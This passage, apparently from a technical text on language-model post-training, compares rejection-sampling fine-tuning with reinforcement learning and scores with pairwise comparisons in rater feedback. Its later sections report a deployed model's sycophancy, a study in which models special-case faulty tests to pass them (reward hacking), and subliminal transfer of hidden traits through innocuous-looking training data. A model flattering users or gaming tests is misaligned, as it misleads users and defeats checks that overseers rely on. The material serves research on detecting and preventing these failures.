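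One proposed explanation is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. To judge a route through a maze, you only have to check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to know which way to turn at every junction. If a simple judge takes fewer examples to learn, the reward model will be more accurate than a policy trained on the same comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are best according to some simple judge, instead of all policies.

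The theory predicts that online training's advantage disappears when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. For two-word summaries, online training added at most about one percentage point to the win rate. When summaries were scored by word overlap with a particular human summary, online training added nothing, because a judge would need to know that summary and could then copy it. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is easy.

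The evidence comes from one task and fairly small models, and the researchers say only that they failed to disprove the idea. The idea also explains less of the results in mathematics, where a program checks the answers and no checker has to be learned. On Chaudhry's easy and mixed prompts, RFT and GRPO used the same number of checks, so GRPO's lead there must come from which answers it checked and how it used the results.

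### RFT between rounds of reinforcement learning

Developers now also use RFT alongside reinforcement learning. The technical report *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes how Tencent trained a model for robots and other physical agents in this way, following a procedure that it credits to DeepSeek's work of 2025. Training went through four stages after pretraining:

1. SFT gave the model broad skills and, with a few tens of thousands of worked examples, a format for writing out its reasoning.
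2. A first round of GRPO improved that reasoning.
3. The resulting model wrote four answers to each of a large set of questions, and the developers used the best of these for RFT.
4. A second round of GRPO made the answers more precise.

The third-stage filter kept responses only if the answer was correct and a language model judged the reasoning to be coherent, free of repetition and based on the image. The developers also favoured questions on which the surviving answers agreed. About a million examples remained.

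The developers fine-tuned the original pretrained checkpoint, rather than the model that had written these examples, on a mix of the new examples and ordinary questions with direct answers. The report gives two main reasons for the RFT stage. First, reinforcement learning improves reasoning but is an inefficient way to extend it to many kinds of question, whereas sampling and filtering can produce examples for all of them. Second, a model has a narrow range of behaviour at the end of reinforcement learning, and restarting from the pretrained checkpoint avoids inheriting it.

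Tencent's developers ran this cycle once and found that sufficient. For the final round of GRPO, they trained one copy of the model on tasks with graded rewards, such as pointing at an object, and another on tasks with right-or-wrong answers, then merged the two copies' weights. The report does not compare the finished model with one trained by reinforcement learning alone, so it does not show how much RFT adds.

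## Is it better to ask raters for scores or for comparisons?

A program that checks a mathematical answer always rates one response at a time. For most other requests, developers have to ask people or another language model either to score each response or to choose between two. The type of feedback they request affects how noisy the labels are and what information they leave out, but it doesn't determine the loss, because developers can convert one type into the other.

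### Raters use scales differently

Suppose a strict rater scores three responses 3, 4 and 5 out of 7, while a lenient rater scores them 5, 6 and 7. The raters agree on the order of the responses and the gaps between them. But a filter that accepts only a 7, like the one OpenAI used for FeedME, would keep one response under the lenient rater's scores and none under the strict rater's. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found a similar difference between human raters, who gave a 7 to a large proportion of responses, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which gave it to fewer than 5 per cent.

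Raters' standards can also drift, for example by becoming stricter as the day goes on. In a comparison, one person judges both responses at the same time, so their overall strictness affects both equally and cancels, much as a per-prompt offset cancels in a pair-wise loss.

Developers can correct for differences in raters' strictness by standardising the scores, which means subtracting the rater's average from each score and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. Both raters' scores then become −1.2, 0 and 1.2. This works only if the raters saw responses of similar quality on average, and it does not correct drift.

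### When comparing beats scoring

Scores can always be turned into an order, so they might seem to contain at least as much information as comparisons. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each task had 100 participants, who were randomly assigned either to give numbers or to choose which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted errors, with a tie counting as half an error.

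| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
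| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answer, so their "error" is the rate at which participants disagreed. Comparing was faster and had a lower error in every task. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two items by scoring each and subtracting. However, the gap was smallest for taglines, which are closer than circles to the open-ended text that alignment raters judge.

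A single comparison still contains less information than a score, so lower error per judgement doesn't settle which is better overall. Shah and colleagues therefore analysed a simple model in which each of d items has a true quality. A score is that quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ_c. A comparison depends on the difference between two qualities plus noise with standard deviation σ_o. With n judgements spread evenly, the best possible method has a worst-case squared error per item of

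- scores: d · σ_c² / n
- comparisons: between 0.0008 · κ · d · σ_o² / n and (5/κ²) · d · σ_o² / n

Here κ depends on the range of true qualities relative to σ_o and is at most ¼. As judgements accumulate, both errors shrink in the same way, so the better choice depends on the noise and the range of qualities, not on the number of items or judgements. Comparisons are the better choice if their noise is low enough.

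The theorem defines "low enough" only very loosely. Even at κ = ¼, it guarantees that comparing is better only if σ_c² is more than 80 times σ_o², which means that the noise in scores has a standard deviation about nine times that of the noise in comparisons. It guarantees that scoring is better only at the opposite extreme. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise first, on a few items with known answers.

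For three of the tasks, they fitted the model to the answers of five randomly chosen participants at a time. For distances, where scores were much noisier than comparisons, comparisons gave about half the squared error (0.17 against 0.33). For spelling mistakes, where the noise was similar, scores did slightly better (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

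### When scores are more reliable

A study of machine translation gave a different result. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), sixteen students scored 800 machine translations from German into English on a scale of 1 to 5, and fourteen others compared them in 400 pairs. The table shows how well raters agreed, measured by Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

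| Judgements used | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, as given | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| All, standardised for each rater | 0.28 | – |
| Only the most self-consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Without the most disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The scores in the last two rows are also standardised. Without any correction, the two forms of feedback were equally reliable. Scores gained most from standardising and from removing inconsistent raters, while comparisons were more reliable when the researchers removed disputed items instead. So standardised scores have an advantage only under some ways of cleaning the data, and the gap between 0.28 and 0.24 was not statistically significant. The third row is based on only eight raters for scores and five for comparisons.

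Individual raters were more consistent with themselves when comparing (α = 0.51) than when scoring (α = 0.40), but this difference was not significant either. They found comparisons slightly easier but had trouble with pairs that were similar or similarly bad. Kreutzer and colleagues point out that nobody can standardise comparisons, so each rater's own way of deciding such pairs stays in the data.

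They then trained a small model to predict quality from each set of judgements. Its predictions correlated with a standard measure of translation errors at −0.22 when it learned from scores and −0.13 when it learned from comparisons (more negative is better). Reinforcement learning raised translation quality from 27.0 BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, to 28.1 with the model trained on scores and 27.8 with the one trained on comparisons. When they replaced the human judgements with artificial ones computed from reference translations, the correlations were −0.26 for scores and −0.13 for comparisons. No raters were involved in that test, so human reliability can't explain the whole advantage of scores. Scores also contain more information per item, which matters when there are only 800 items.

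### How often do ratings and rankings disagree?

Bansal and colleagues collected both scores and comparisons for the same responses, written by Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. They ranked the responses by score and checked the rankings against the separate comparisons, which allowed ties. The two did not match about 60 per cent of the time, both for human raters and for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

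| Outcome for a pair of responses | Humans, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in one, winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Scores and comparisons favor opposite responses much less often than the headline figure suggests. Most disagreements are pairs with a winner under one form of feedback and a tie under the other, and ties were more common with scores.

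Raters also disagree when they answer the same question. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's comparisons agreed with the verdict of three others 62.7 per cent of the time, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, the human ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63 per cent of the time. Much of the inconsistency may therefore come from ordinary disagreement between raters rather than from the format.

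Whether raters give scores or make comparisons seems to change what they notice in some cases. In one example, people who compared two answers chose the denser one and found the other dull, while people who scored the answers separately marked the denser one down for not following the instructions.

Whether people scored or compared responses also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with those of an older OpenAI model, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate from 33.9 to 45.1 per cent, and the score-trained one raised it only to 39.2. When people scored the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the score-trained one. AlpacaEval and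 ArenaHard both rely on comparisons, so they may favour models trained on comparisons.

### Collecting both

NVIDIA collected both scores and comparisons from the same raters. The original HelpSteer2 ratings scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released the comparisons that those raters made right after scoring. Raters had to say whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could not call a tie, but they could mark both responses as too bad to compare, which adds an absolute judgement to the comparison.

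Scores and comparisons agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness scores and the strength of preference. This is probably higher than in Bansal and colleagues' data partly because each rater gave both judgements in one sitting. But a five-point scale is too coarse to record some differences. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, the raters still showed a consistent preference for one of them 45.5 per cent of the time.

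Wang and colleagues used these data to train reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model picks the better of two responses.

| Training data and loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores, squared error | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, each loss multiplied by the strength of preference | 92.7 |
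| Scores first, then comparisons multiplied by strength | 93.7 |

Scores and comparisons did about equally well once the loss used the strength of preference, and combining them did best. The differences are small, but they suggest that using the strength of preference matters more than whether raters give scores or comparisons. Early experiments gave poor results when the researchers derived comparisons from the scores instead of asking raters for them.

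A reward model trained on scores also gives outputs with a fixed meaning, such as 4 for a perfectly helpful response. This matters for point-wise training because developers can keep every response above a threshold. The best model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss gave rewards between −33.5 and 2.7, which are meaningful only relative to the rewards for other responses to the same prompt. Developers can use it to select the best of ten responses, but not to determine whether that response is good.

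A comparison alone doesn't show how good either response is. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 gave equal scores to about 17 per cent of pairs, and the responses in such a pair may both be excellent or both be terrible. *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) uses the scores to treat these cases differently. If both responses score at least 7 out of 10, the loss only trains the model to imitate the preferred one. If both score below 4, the loss only lowers the probability of the rejected one.

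### What comparisons cannot decide

The size of a preference also matters when a model can't improve everywhere at once. Suppose a developer has to choose between two models that differ on two prompts. Model 1 corrects a dangerous error in an answer about medication, and model 2 improves the style of a birthday message. The table shows what each improvement might be worth to two developers.

| Improvement | Better model | Value to developer P | Value to developer Q |
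|---|---|---|---|
| Correct medical answer | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Better style in the birthday message | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Developer P should choose model 1, and developer Q, who perhaps makes a tool for greeting cards, should choose model 2. But their comparisons are identical, because both prefer model 1's answer on the first prompt and model 2's on the second. An algorithm given only these comparisons has to choose the same model for both developers, so it is wrong for one of them, no matter how many more comparisons of the same kind it gets.

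*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses this argument to prove that no algorithm can always find the most preferred model from comparisons alone. The result applies to DPO and to reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on comparisons.

The proof assumes that comparing the same two responses always gives the same result. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the result is random, and one can infer how much better a response is from how often it wins. Whitfill and Slocum reply that this win rate measures how obvious an improvement is rather than how important. Nearly everyone prefers a text without a spelling mistake and an answer without a dangerous medical error, so both win almost every time. Most datasets also lack the repeated comparisons needed to measure the win rate.

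The theorem does not show that developers need a point-wise loss or an absolute score for each response. Whitfill and Slocum prove that adding any constant to the rewards for one prompt leaves the preference between models unchanged, so only the gaps between responses matter. Those gaps must be measured in a unit that means the same on every prompt. An ordinary rating scale may not provide one, because nothing ensures that a step from 2 to 3 is worth as much on one prompt as on another.

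### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum used money as a common unit. They asked five labellers for the most they would pay to get the better of two responses instead of the worse one, and collected more than 25,000 judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH dataset. The payments were hypothetical, and for part of the data the labellers valued improvements relative to a reference improvement instead of in money. The researchers divided each labeller's values by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale.

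Labellers reported that naming a price took only 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing the better response. In one pair, an answer explaining common data structures was preferred to a spreadsheet error message, with a label of 6.34. In another, a slightly more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family" was preferred, with a label of 0.13. When several people labelled the same small set, they agreed about 67 per cent of the time.

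The training loss, cardinal DPO (CDPO), is REBEL's squared loss with the price as the target instead of the difference between two rewards. It is pair-wise because each label measures the gap in value between two responses, not the value of a single response.

In a first experiment, labellers chose between two models that differed on three prompts. CDPO favoured the labellers' preferred model 90.3 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent for DPO. The problem was simplified, with one adjustable parameter, and Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several designs before expanding this one because its early results were promising. In a second experiment, which used a reward model in place of people, CDPO reached an average reward 50 per cent higher than DPO's. This shows what CDPO could achieve with exact gaps, but the experiment didn't test whether people can supply them.

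The third experiment trained Mistral-7B on the human prices. The first five rows show how often each trained model ranked held-out pairs correctly, using h (β times the log-ratio) as the score for each response.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, according to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
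| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on ArenaHard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better than DPO on the important pairs and worse on style, as the theory predicts. But both methods were close to guessing on the full set, and the results depended heavily on β. At β = 0.01, CDPO ranked 65 per cent of all pairs correctly and DPO 50 per cent, while at β = 0.25 both fell to 34 per cent. The argument for measuring gaps is sound, but there is still little evidence that people's stated prices improve a real chat model.

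### Language models as judges

Developers now often use a language model as the judge, and they must still decide whether to ask it for scores or comparisons. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The correlation with reference scores was 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in GPT-5's scores, and these don't help in choosing among responses to one prompt. Choosing the highest-scoring response achieved 21 per cent of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random choice.

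GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so many responses tied. When Landesberg asked it to compare 7,000 pairs directly, ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 per cent, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21.1 to 61.2 per cent. Among pairs that had tied on GPT-5's scores but had different reference scores, the direct comparison was right 78.5 per cent of the time. GPT-5 could evidently tell many of these responses apart, but its scores did not reflect the difference.

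Four responses need four scores but six comparisons. When Landesberg accounted for the extra text that GPT-5 had to process, comparing every pair lost its advantage and did worse than scoring. A better judge can also make up for the disadvantages of scoring. On a sample of 500 prompts, single scores from GPT-5.2 achieved 69.4 per cent of the possible improvement.

Comparisons can also be more easily swayed by style than scores are. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers and told a model to rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style without changing its content. Four open models then judged the pairs again. Their verdicts flipped in about 35 per cent of cases when they compared the answers directly, but only 9 per cent when they scored each answer separately.

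Part of this robustness may come from ties, since two answers that often get the same score leave fewer preferences to reverse. On answers of equal quality, the models gave identical scores at least 84 per cent of the time, but called a tie in at most 7.3 per cent of comparisons. Another test suggests that ties don't fully explain the robustness. When one answer broke some of the user's formatting instructions, an assertive rewrite made comparisons much less accurate but left single scores about as accurate as before.

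Comparisons by language models can also be inconsistent. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, a 2026 study of search results, between 24 and 45 per cent of verdicts changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two texts. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that such figures make judges look worse than they are, because most inconsistencies involve texts of nearly equal quality, where a mistake hardly affects the overall ranking. But DPO gives every pair in its training data the same weight, so inconsistent labels on close pairs could matter more in DPO training than in a ranking.

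Some of the apparent advantage of comparisons comes from poorly calibrated scores. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that language models judged papers better by comparing them, but that the advantage disappeared after recalibration. The models ranked the papers similarly with both methods, but their scores were badly placed on the scale. A developer using a point-wise filter can fix this by basing the threshold on the scores the judge actually gives instead of the wording of the scale.

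A reference answer can help raters both score and compare responses. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, gave eleven open models a reference answer by GPT-4o and told them how to use it. The models' average accuracy in comparing responses rose from 73.7 to 79.1 per cent. References also improved the scoring of single responses.

### Thumbs-up data from users

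Losses such as KTO can train directly on ratings from the users of a deployed product, but these may be much noisier than those from paid raters. Kreutzer and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to use 148,000 user ratings on a five-star scale to improve the translation of product titles on a shopping site. Training on these ratings failed, although the same methods worked with simulated ratings, and the team blamed unreliable judgements.

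Besides giving noisy ratings, users can agree on the wrong thing. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what happened in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025).

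The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside other changes. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, although a thumbs down is often a useful sign that something went wrong. OpenAI does not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. The ratings were also used as a reward in reinforcement learning, so this case is evidence about the data and not about point-wise losses.

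Asking the same users for comparisons might not have prevented the problem. OpenAI had tested the update against the existing model on a small share of users, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the other results. Standardising each user's ratings would not have helped either, since it removes differences between raters and leaves any preference they share.

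## What else does a model learn from a highly rated response?

A rating covers only some features of a response, such as whether the answer is correct, but supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every token. The model also learns features that the rater ignored or could not see. This can happen even if every rating is right, so it differs from GPT-4o's sycophancy, where the users' ratings themselves may have favoured agreeable answers.

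### What filtering leaves unchanged

Divide a response into u, the features that affect its rating, and v, everything else. In a mathematics solution, u might be the final answer and v the wording and the reasoning. If the responses come from a source π_s and pass the filter with probability a(x,u), the kept responses follow

π_kept(u,v|x) = [π_s(u|x) · a(x,u) / Σ_u′ π_s(u′|x) · a(x,u′)] · π_s(v|u,x)

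The filter changes how often each u appears, but it doesn't change the source's distribution of v for a given u. Suppose 40 per cent of the source's correct solutions open with a compliment to the user, compared with 5 per cent of the model's own. If the filter checks only the answer, 40 per cent of the solutions it keeps will still open with a compliment, and SFT on them will move the model from 5 per cent towards 40 per cent.

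If the model wrote the samples itself, in response to the same prompts, it already produces v in the right proportions and has little to learn about it. The risk arises when the samples come from another source, such as human writers, another model, or the same model under a different prompt.

The optimum of the KL-regularised objective doesn't depend on who wrote the training responses. If the reward depends only on u, the optimum keeps v as it is in the reference policy. DPO aims at this optimum, and a compliment that appears in both responses of a pair largely cancels out. But if one model wrote all the preferred responses and another all the rejected ones, as in Hugging Face's data for SmolLM3, DPO trains on every consistent difference between the two models, including those unrelated to quality.

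### Why correct answers can teach guessing

The source of a response may have facts that the model lacks. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed the consequences of this in a 2023 talk, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the textbook. He argued that supervised learning is not enough to stop a language model from hallucinating, or stating false things as facts.

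In Schulman's account, a model learns facts with varying certainty during pretraining, and fine-tuning mostly teaches it how to turn them into answers. A target answer that states a fact the model knows teaches it to answer from its knowledge, but if the model doesn't know the fact, it learns to write a confident answer of the right kind whether or not it knows one. A target of "I don't know" for something the model knows teaches it to withhold knowledge. The person writing the targets can't see what the model knows, so they can't choose the right target for each question. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Schulman called one result "pattern completion behavior", in which the model fails to express its uncertainty.

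A filter with a pass mark either keeps a response or rejects it, so it must treat "I don't know" like a correct answer or like a wrong one. Rewards can separate all three. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, "I don't know" gets 0 and a wrong answer gets −4. If a model is right with probability p, its expected reward for answering is p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.8. Reinforcement learning with these rewards would favour answering only when the model is more than 80 per cent likely to be right, provided that the model can detect its own uncertainty.

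Comparisons can also rank "I don't know" above a wrong answer and below a correct one, and so can a point-wise loss that gives wrong answers a negative weight. But a model can learn when to decline from pair-wise data only if the data include such comparisons, and a dataset in which every response is a confident answer has none.

### Experiments with unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, 2024) tested part of this argument with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They asked it short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, and sorted the questions by how often it already answered them correctly. A fact counted as unknown if the model never produced it in 170 attempts with different example questions in the prompt. They then fine-tuned the model on correct answers from each group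 and tested it on new questions.

| Training questions | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy after 50 passes on the best-known test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes answered correctly | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Correct only when sampling at a higher temperature | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

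After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model got nearly half the questions in the last column wrong, although it had answered them reliably before. In datasets that mixed known and unknown facts, accuracy was close to a linear function of what the model had learned:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 · (share of the dataset that is known and fitted) − 8.3 · (share that is unknown and fitted)

With equal numbers of both, fitting only the known half gives about 40.6, and fitting everything gives about 36.4.

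The same experiments also give reasons to worry less about this in practice. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so it had learned few of them when it performed best, after five to ten passes through the data. Removing them made almost no difference if training stopped then. The model did better after training on facts it only sometimes got right than after training on the most familiar ones. The researchers measured wrong answers to questions that all had an answer, so these results don't show whether the model had lost an ability to say "I don't know".

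Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also offers some protection, because a fact that the model never gets right in 170 attempts will rarely appear in a handful of its own samples. Human demonstrations and samples from other models, both of which OpenAI used for FeedME, lack this protection.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises two other findings that suggest different mechanisms. Kang and colleagues found that when a fine-tuned model is given an unfamiliar question, it imitates the answers to unfamiliar questions in its training data. This fits Schulman's account and implies that training the model to answer those questions with "I don't know" should teach it to decline. Sun and colleagues found that the words of newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts, which could cause errors even if the model hasn't learned a general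 habit of guessing. Gekhman and colleagues note that DPO may add new knowledge too, but they tested only SFT.

### Reasoning that the filter did not judge

A filter that checks only the final answer lets through whatever reasoning led to it. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025), training on this unchecked reasoning made a model cheat more often, although the training data contained no cheating.

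The task was to write short programs. Each prompt included test cases, one of which was wrong. In one problem, for example, the program had to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. The only way to pass every test was to add a special case for the wrong one, which the researchers counted as a hack. Azarbal and colleagues then took three steps:

1. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions under a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's request) that told it to pass the tests even if this required special cases. It hacked 28 per cent of the time.
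2. They drew ten samples per problem, selected solutions that were not hacks, and removed any remaining hacks with the help of another language model and manual checks. This left 146 honest solutions.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions with the system prompt removed.

The resulting model hacked significantly more often than the baseline on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the system prompt during training, the same solutions made the model hack less.

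Azarbal and colleagues attribute the increase to the reasoning the model wrote before each program. In half of the 146 solutions, this reasoning mentioned the test cases. In 32 per cent it included a stated intention to pass them, and in 20 per cent a note that a test was wrong. In the problem above, the model wrote that it could work around the wrong test, then wrote the correct function anyway. Training on such text makes the model more likely to consider hacking, and it will sometimes go on to do so.

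For example, suppose a model reasons about passing the tests in 20 per cent of its solutions and hacks in half of those, for a hack rate of 10 per cent. If training makes this reasoning appear in 50 per cent of solutions, and the model hacks in 30 per cent of those, the hack rate rises to 15 per cent. A model that fitted the training data perfectly would never hack, because no training example contains a hack. The hack rate therefore rises only if the model learns the reasoning faster than the honest ending, and longer training might reverse the rise.

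Results on other models fit this account. The same 146 solutions made GPT-4o hack more, but they made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hack less. In every model, removing the system prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. Azarbal and colleagues also report that their honest data produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. But, as a commenter pointed out, the ordinary training kept the system prompt, so that model could have learned to hack only when told to.

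The obvious missing experiment is to train on the programs without the reasoning, and Azarbal agreed that this would be very informative. The researchers confirmed the effect only on this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they are almost certain that the effect does not explain why leading models hacked at the time. But developers do sample responses under one prompt and train on them under another. On hard problems, for example, STaR gives the model the answer, has it write an explanation, and then trains on that explanation with the answer removed from the prompt.

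Online reinforcement learning normally samples and trains under the same prompt, which removes this mismatch, but it still reinforces whatever reasoning precedes a rewarded answer. DPO with honest solutions preferred over hacks would probably do better than filtering here. Reasoning about the tests should be more common before hacks, so training would discourage it.

### Traits in data that look harmless

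A careful reader could have spotted the suspicious reasoning in those solutions, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can also pass on a trait through data that have no visible connection to it. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then have it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers and use the rest to train a "student" model with SFT. The student never sees the system prompt, but after training it names cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

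Cloud and colleagues observed the effect when teacher and student shared a base model, and they explained it by their shared starting point. The reasoning is easiest to follow for a squared-error loss. Suppose the student has parameters θ₀ and the teacher has θ₀ + d, where d is the small change that gave it the trait. Write J for the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J·d, so one training step of size η moves the student by

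η · Jᵀ · J · d

The inner product of this step with d is η · |J·d|², which is never negative. The step therefore moves the student towards the teacher in parameter space, or at least not away from it, whatever the inputs are about. If the two models started from different parameters, their J matrices differ and the product can have either sign. The argument covers only one small step and does not guarantee that the trait will appear in the student's behaviour.

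Later experiments gave conflicting results on how strict the condition is. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction for three animals. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between differently initialised models, but it was usually much weaker. They trained many students with different settings and counted those that favoured the target animal more than every control student did. The table shows these counts and the median gain among those students, in percentage points of probability. "Data" means the order of the training text for Pythia and the choice of text for OLMo.

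| Shared by teacher and student | Pythia, students above every control | Pythia, median gain | OLMo, students above every control | OLMo, median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting parameters only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Shared initialisation therefore seems to strengthen the effect without being necessary. Most of these models were small, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage their general language ability. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can also pass between models when the prompts cover a broad range of topics, though responses to such prompts can contain more meaningful clues than lists of numbers.

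In some models, much of the transfer comes from how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. These sequences kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), other work traced the effect to the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens, and ignoring those tokens in training removed most of the effect.

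The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. When they used Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing, the share of answers that named wolves rose from 8.9 to as much as 50.4 per cent. When they tested the same model without that prompt, the share was 12.9 per cent. They found no effect when they trained all the model's parameters instead of a small set of added weights, although Tang and colleagues did find one in Pythia when training all parameters.

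Screening may also miss problems in data less artificial than number sequences. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Developers also often train a model on data from a closely related one. Tencent did this with its robotics model, fine-tuning the original checkpoint on text from a version that had gone through reinforcement learning, which meets the condition of a shared starting point. If the later version has acquired an unwanted trait, restarting from the checkpoint may not remove it.

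### Preference labels and fresh samples can carry traits too

Subliminal learning can occur even when the student writes the responses, because the choice among them can carry the trait. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student model wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A judge, another copy of the same model, calculated how much more likely it would be to write each sequence if told to love a certain animal. The sequence with the largest increase became the preferred response, and the one with the smallest became the rejected response.

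Magistrali and colleagues trained students on these labels and on the same labels reversed, then compared how much the two groups favoured the animal. SFT on the preferred sequences produced a small difference for all three animals tested. With DPO, the difference was about eleven times as large for cats and six times as large for lions, but no larger for pandas. DPO used up to 30,000 examples and SFT only 10,000, so the choice of loss may not explain the whole gap. DPO should still have a stronger effect, because it trains on the difference between the two responses, and here they differed systematically only in the hidden signal.

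A second round of sampling and labelling strengthened the effect under SFT and weakened it under DPO. In a more realistic version, the judge had to name its preferred response, and the results were inconsistent and often in the wrong direction. The effect may therefore be much weaker with an ordinary language-model judge.

Tang and colleagues tested online training in which the student continued ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Preferences, such as a favourite animal, still passed from teacher to student, including in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. A checker that marks a numerical answer right or wrong gives far less information than these probabilities and has no such preferences to transmit, so online training against one should be much safer in this respect.

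### Asking for the unwanted trait

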